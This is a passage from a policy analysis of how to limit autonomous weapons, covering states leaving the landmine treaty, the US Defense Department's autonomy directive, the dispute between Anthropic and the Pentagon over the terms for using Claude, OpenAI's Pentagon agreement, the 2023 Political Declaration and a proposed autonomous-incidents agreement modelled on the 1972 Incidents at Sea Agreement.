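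States also abandon limits on possession when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty against anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia, though none of them was at war. They had to give six months' notice, which gave their neighbours some warning, and they needed time to buy or make new mines. An army needs only to change a setting to break a ban on autonomous targeting, so a ban on possessing autonomous weapons that still allowed piloted drones would give hardly more warning than a ban on use.

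### National rules and company rules

The American directive on autonomy in weapons covers development and fielding as well as use. The January 2023 version says weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but a person need not approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

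The directive therefore covers earlier stages than the Geneva text, but it binds only the Pentagon, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. In July 2026, as the United States pushed to release fully autonomous weapons, a Just Security article argued against overhauling the directive's definitions.

A supplier can also try to limit use. Anthropic, an American AI company, provided its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people, although he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence. The following day President Trump ordered federal agencies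 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for the forbidden uses but that a company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Their argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive, and commanders cannot rely on software that its maker may restrict during a war. Anthropic's argument was about safety as well as ethics. An engineer who thinks a product will fail in a weapon has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the law allows it.

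OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. According to OpenAI, it allows all lawful uses but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so it is unclear how many weapons this would rule out, and a new directive could rule out fewer. A company's limits also affect only weapons that run on its software. Most drones that recognise targets use small, specialised programs that many firms can write.

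### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can also reduce the danger without giving up weapons, through confidence-building measures. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states have pledged to test military AI, train its users, review its legality and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration covers development as well as use, but it is not binding and provides for no inspections. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, so it does little to reassure the states that fear each other most.

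In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a narrower autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Soviet and American warships had been harassing each other at close range, and two had collided in 1967. The two governments agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other, would signal their movements, and would exchange information after an incident. Their navies also met every year to discuss complaints. The 1972 agreement did not limit the number of ships or what they carried, and it survived the worst years of the later Cold War.

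An agreement on autonomous weapons could set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces, and give officers a channel for explaining a malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas. Such rules would address accidental escalation. If two navies had agreed that their drones would hold fire for five minutes after an unexplained flash, the exchange between swarms in the earlier example would not have started.

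Both sides would gain from preventing a battle that neither wanted, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a ban. They could also see many breaches themselves, such as a drone coming too close. But the agreement would not stop a deliberate attack, and an aggressor could exploit the five-minute pause by striking first. Markings could also help an attacker. A captain in 1972 could see that the other ship had a crew and could call it by radio. An uncrewed boat would have to show or broadcast that it was autonomous, and broadcasting would make it easier to find and sink.
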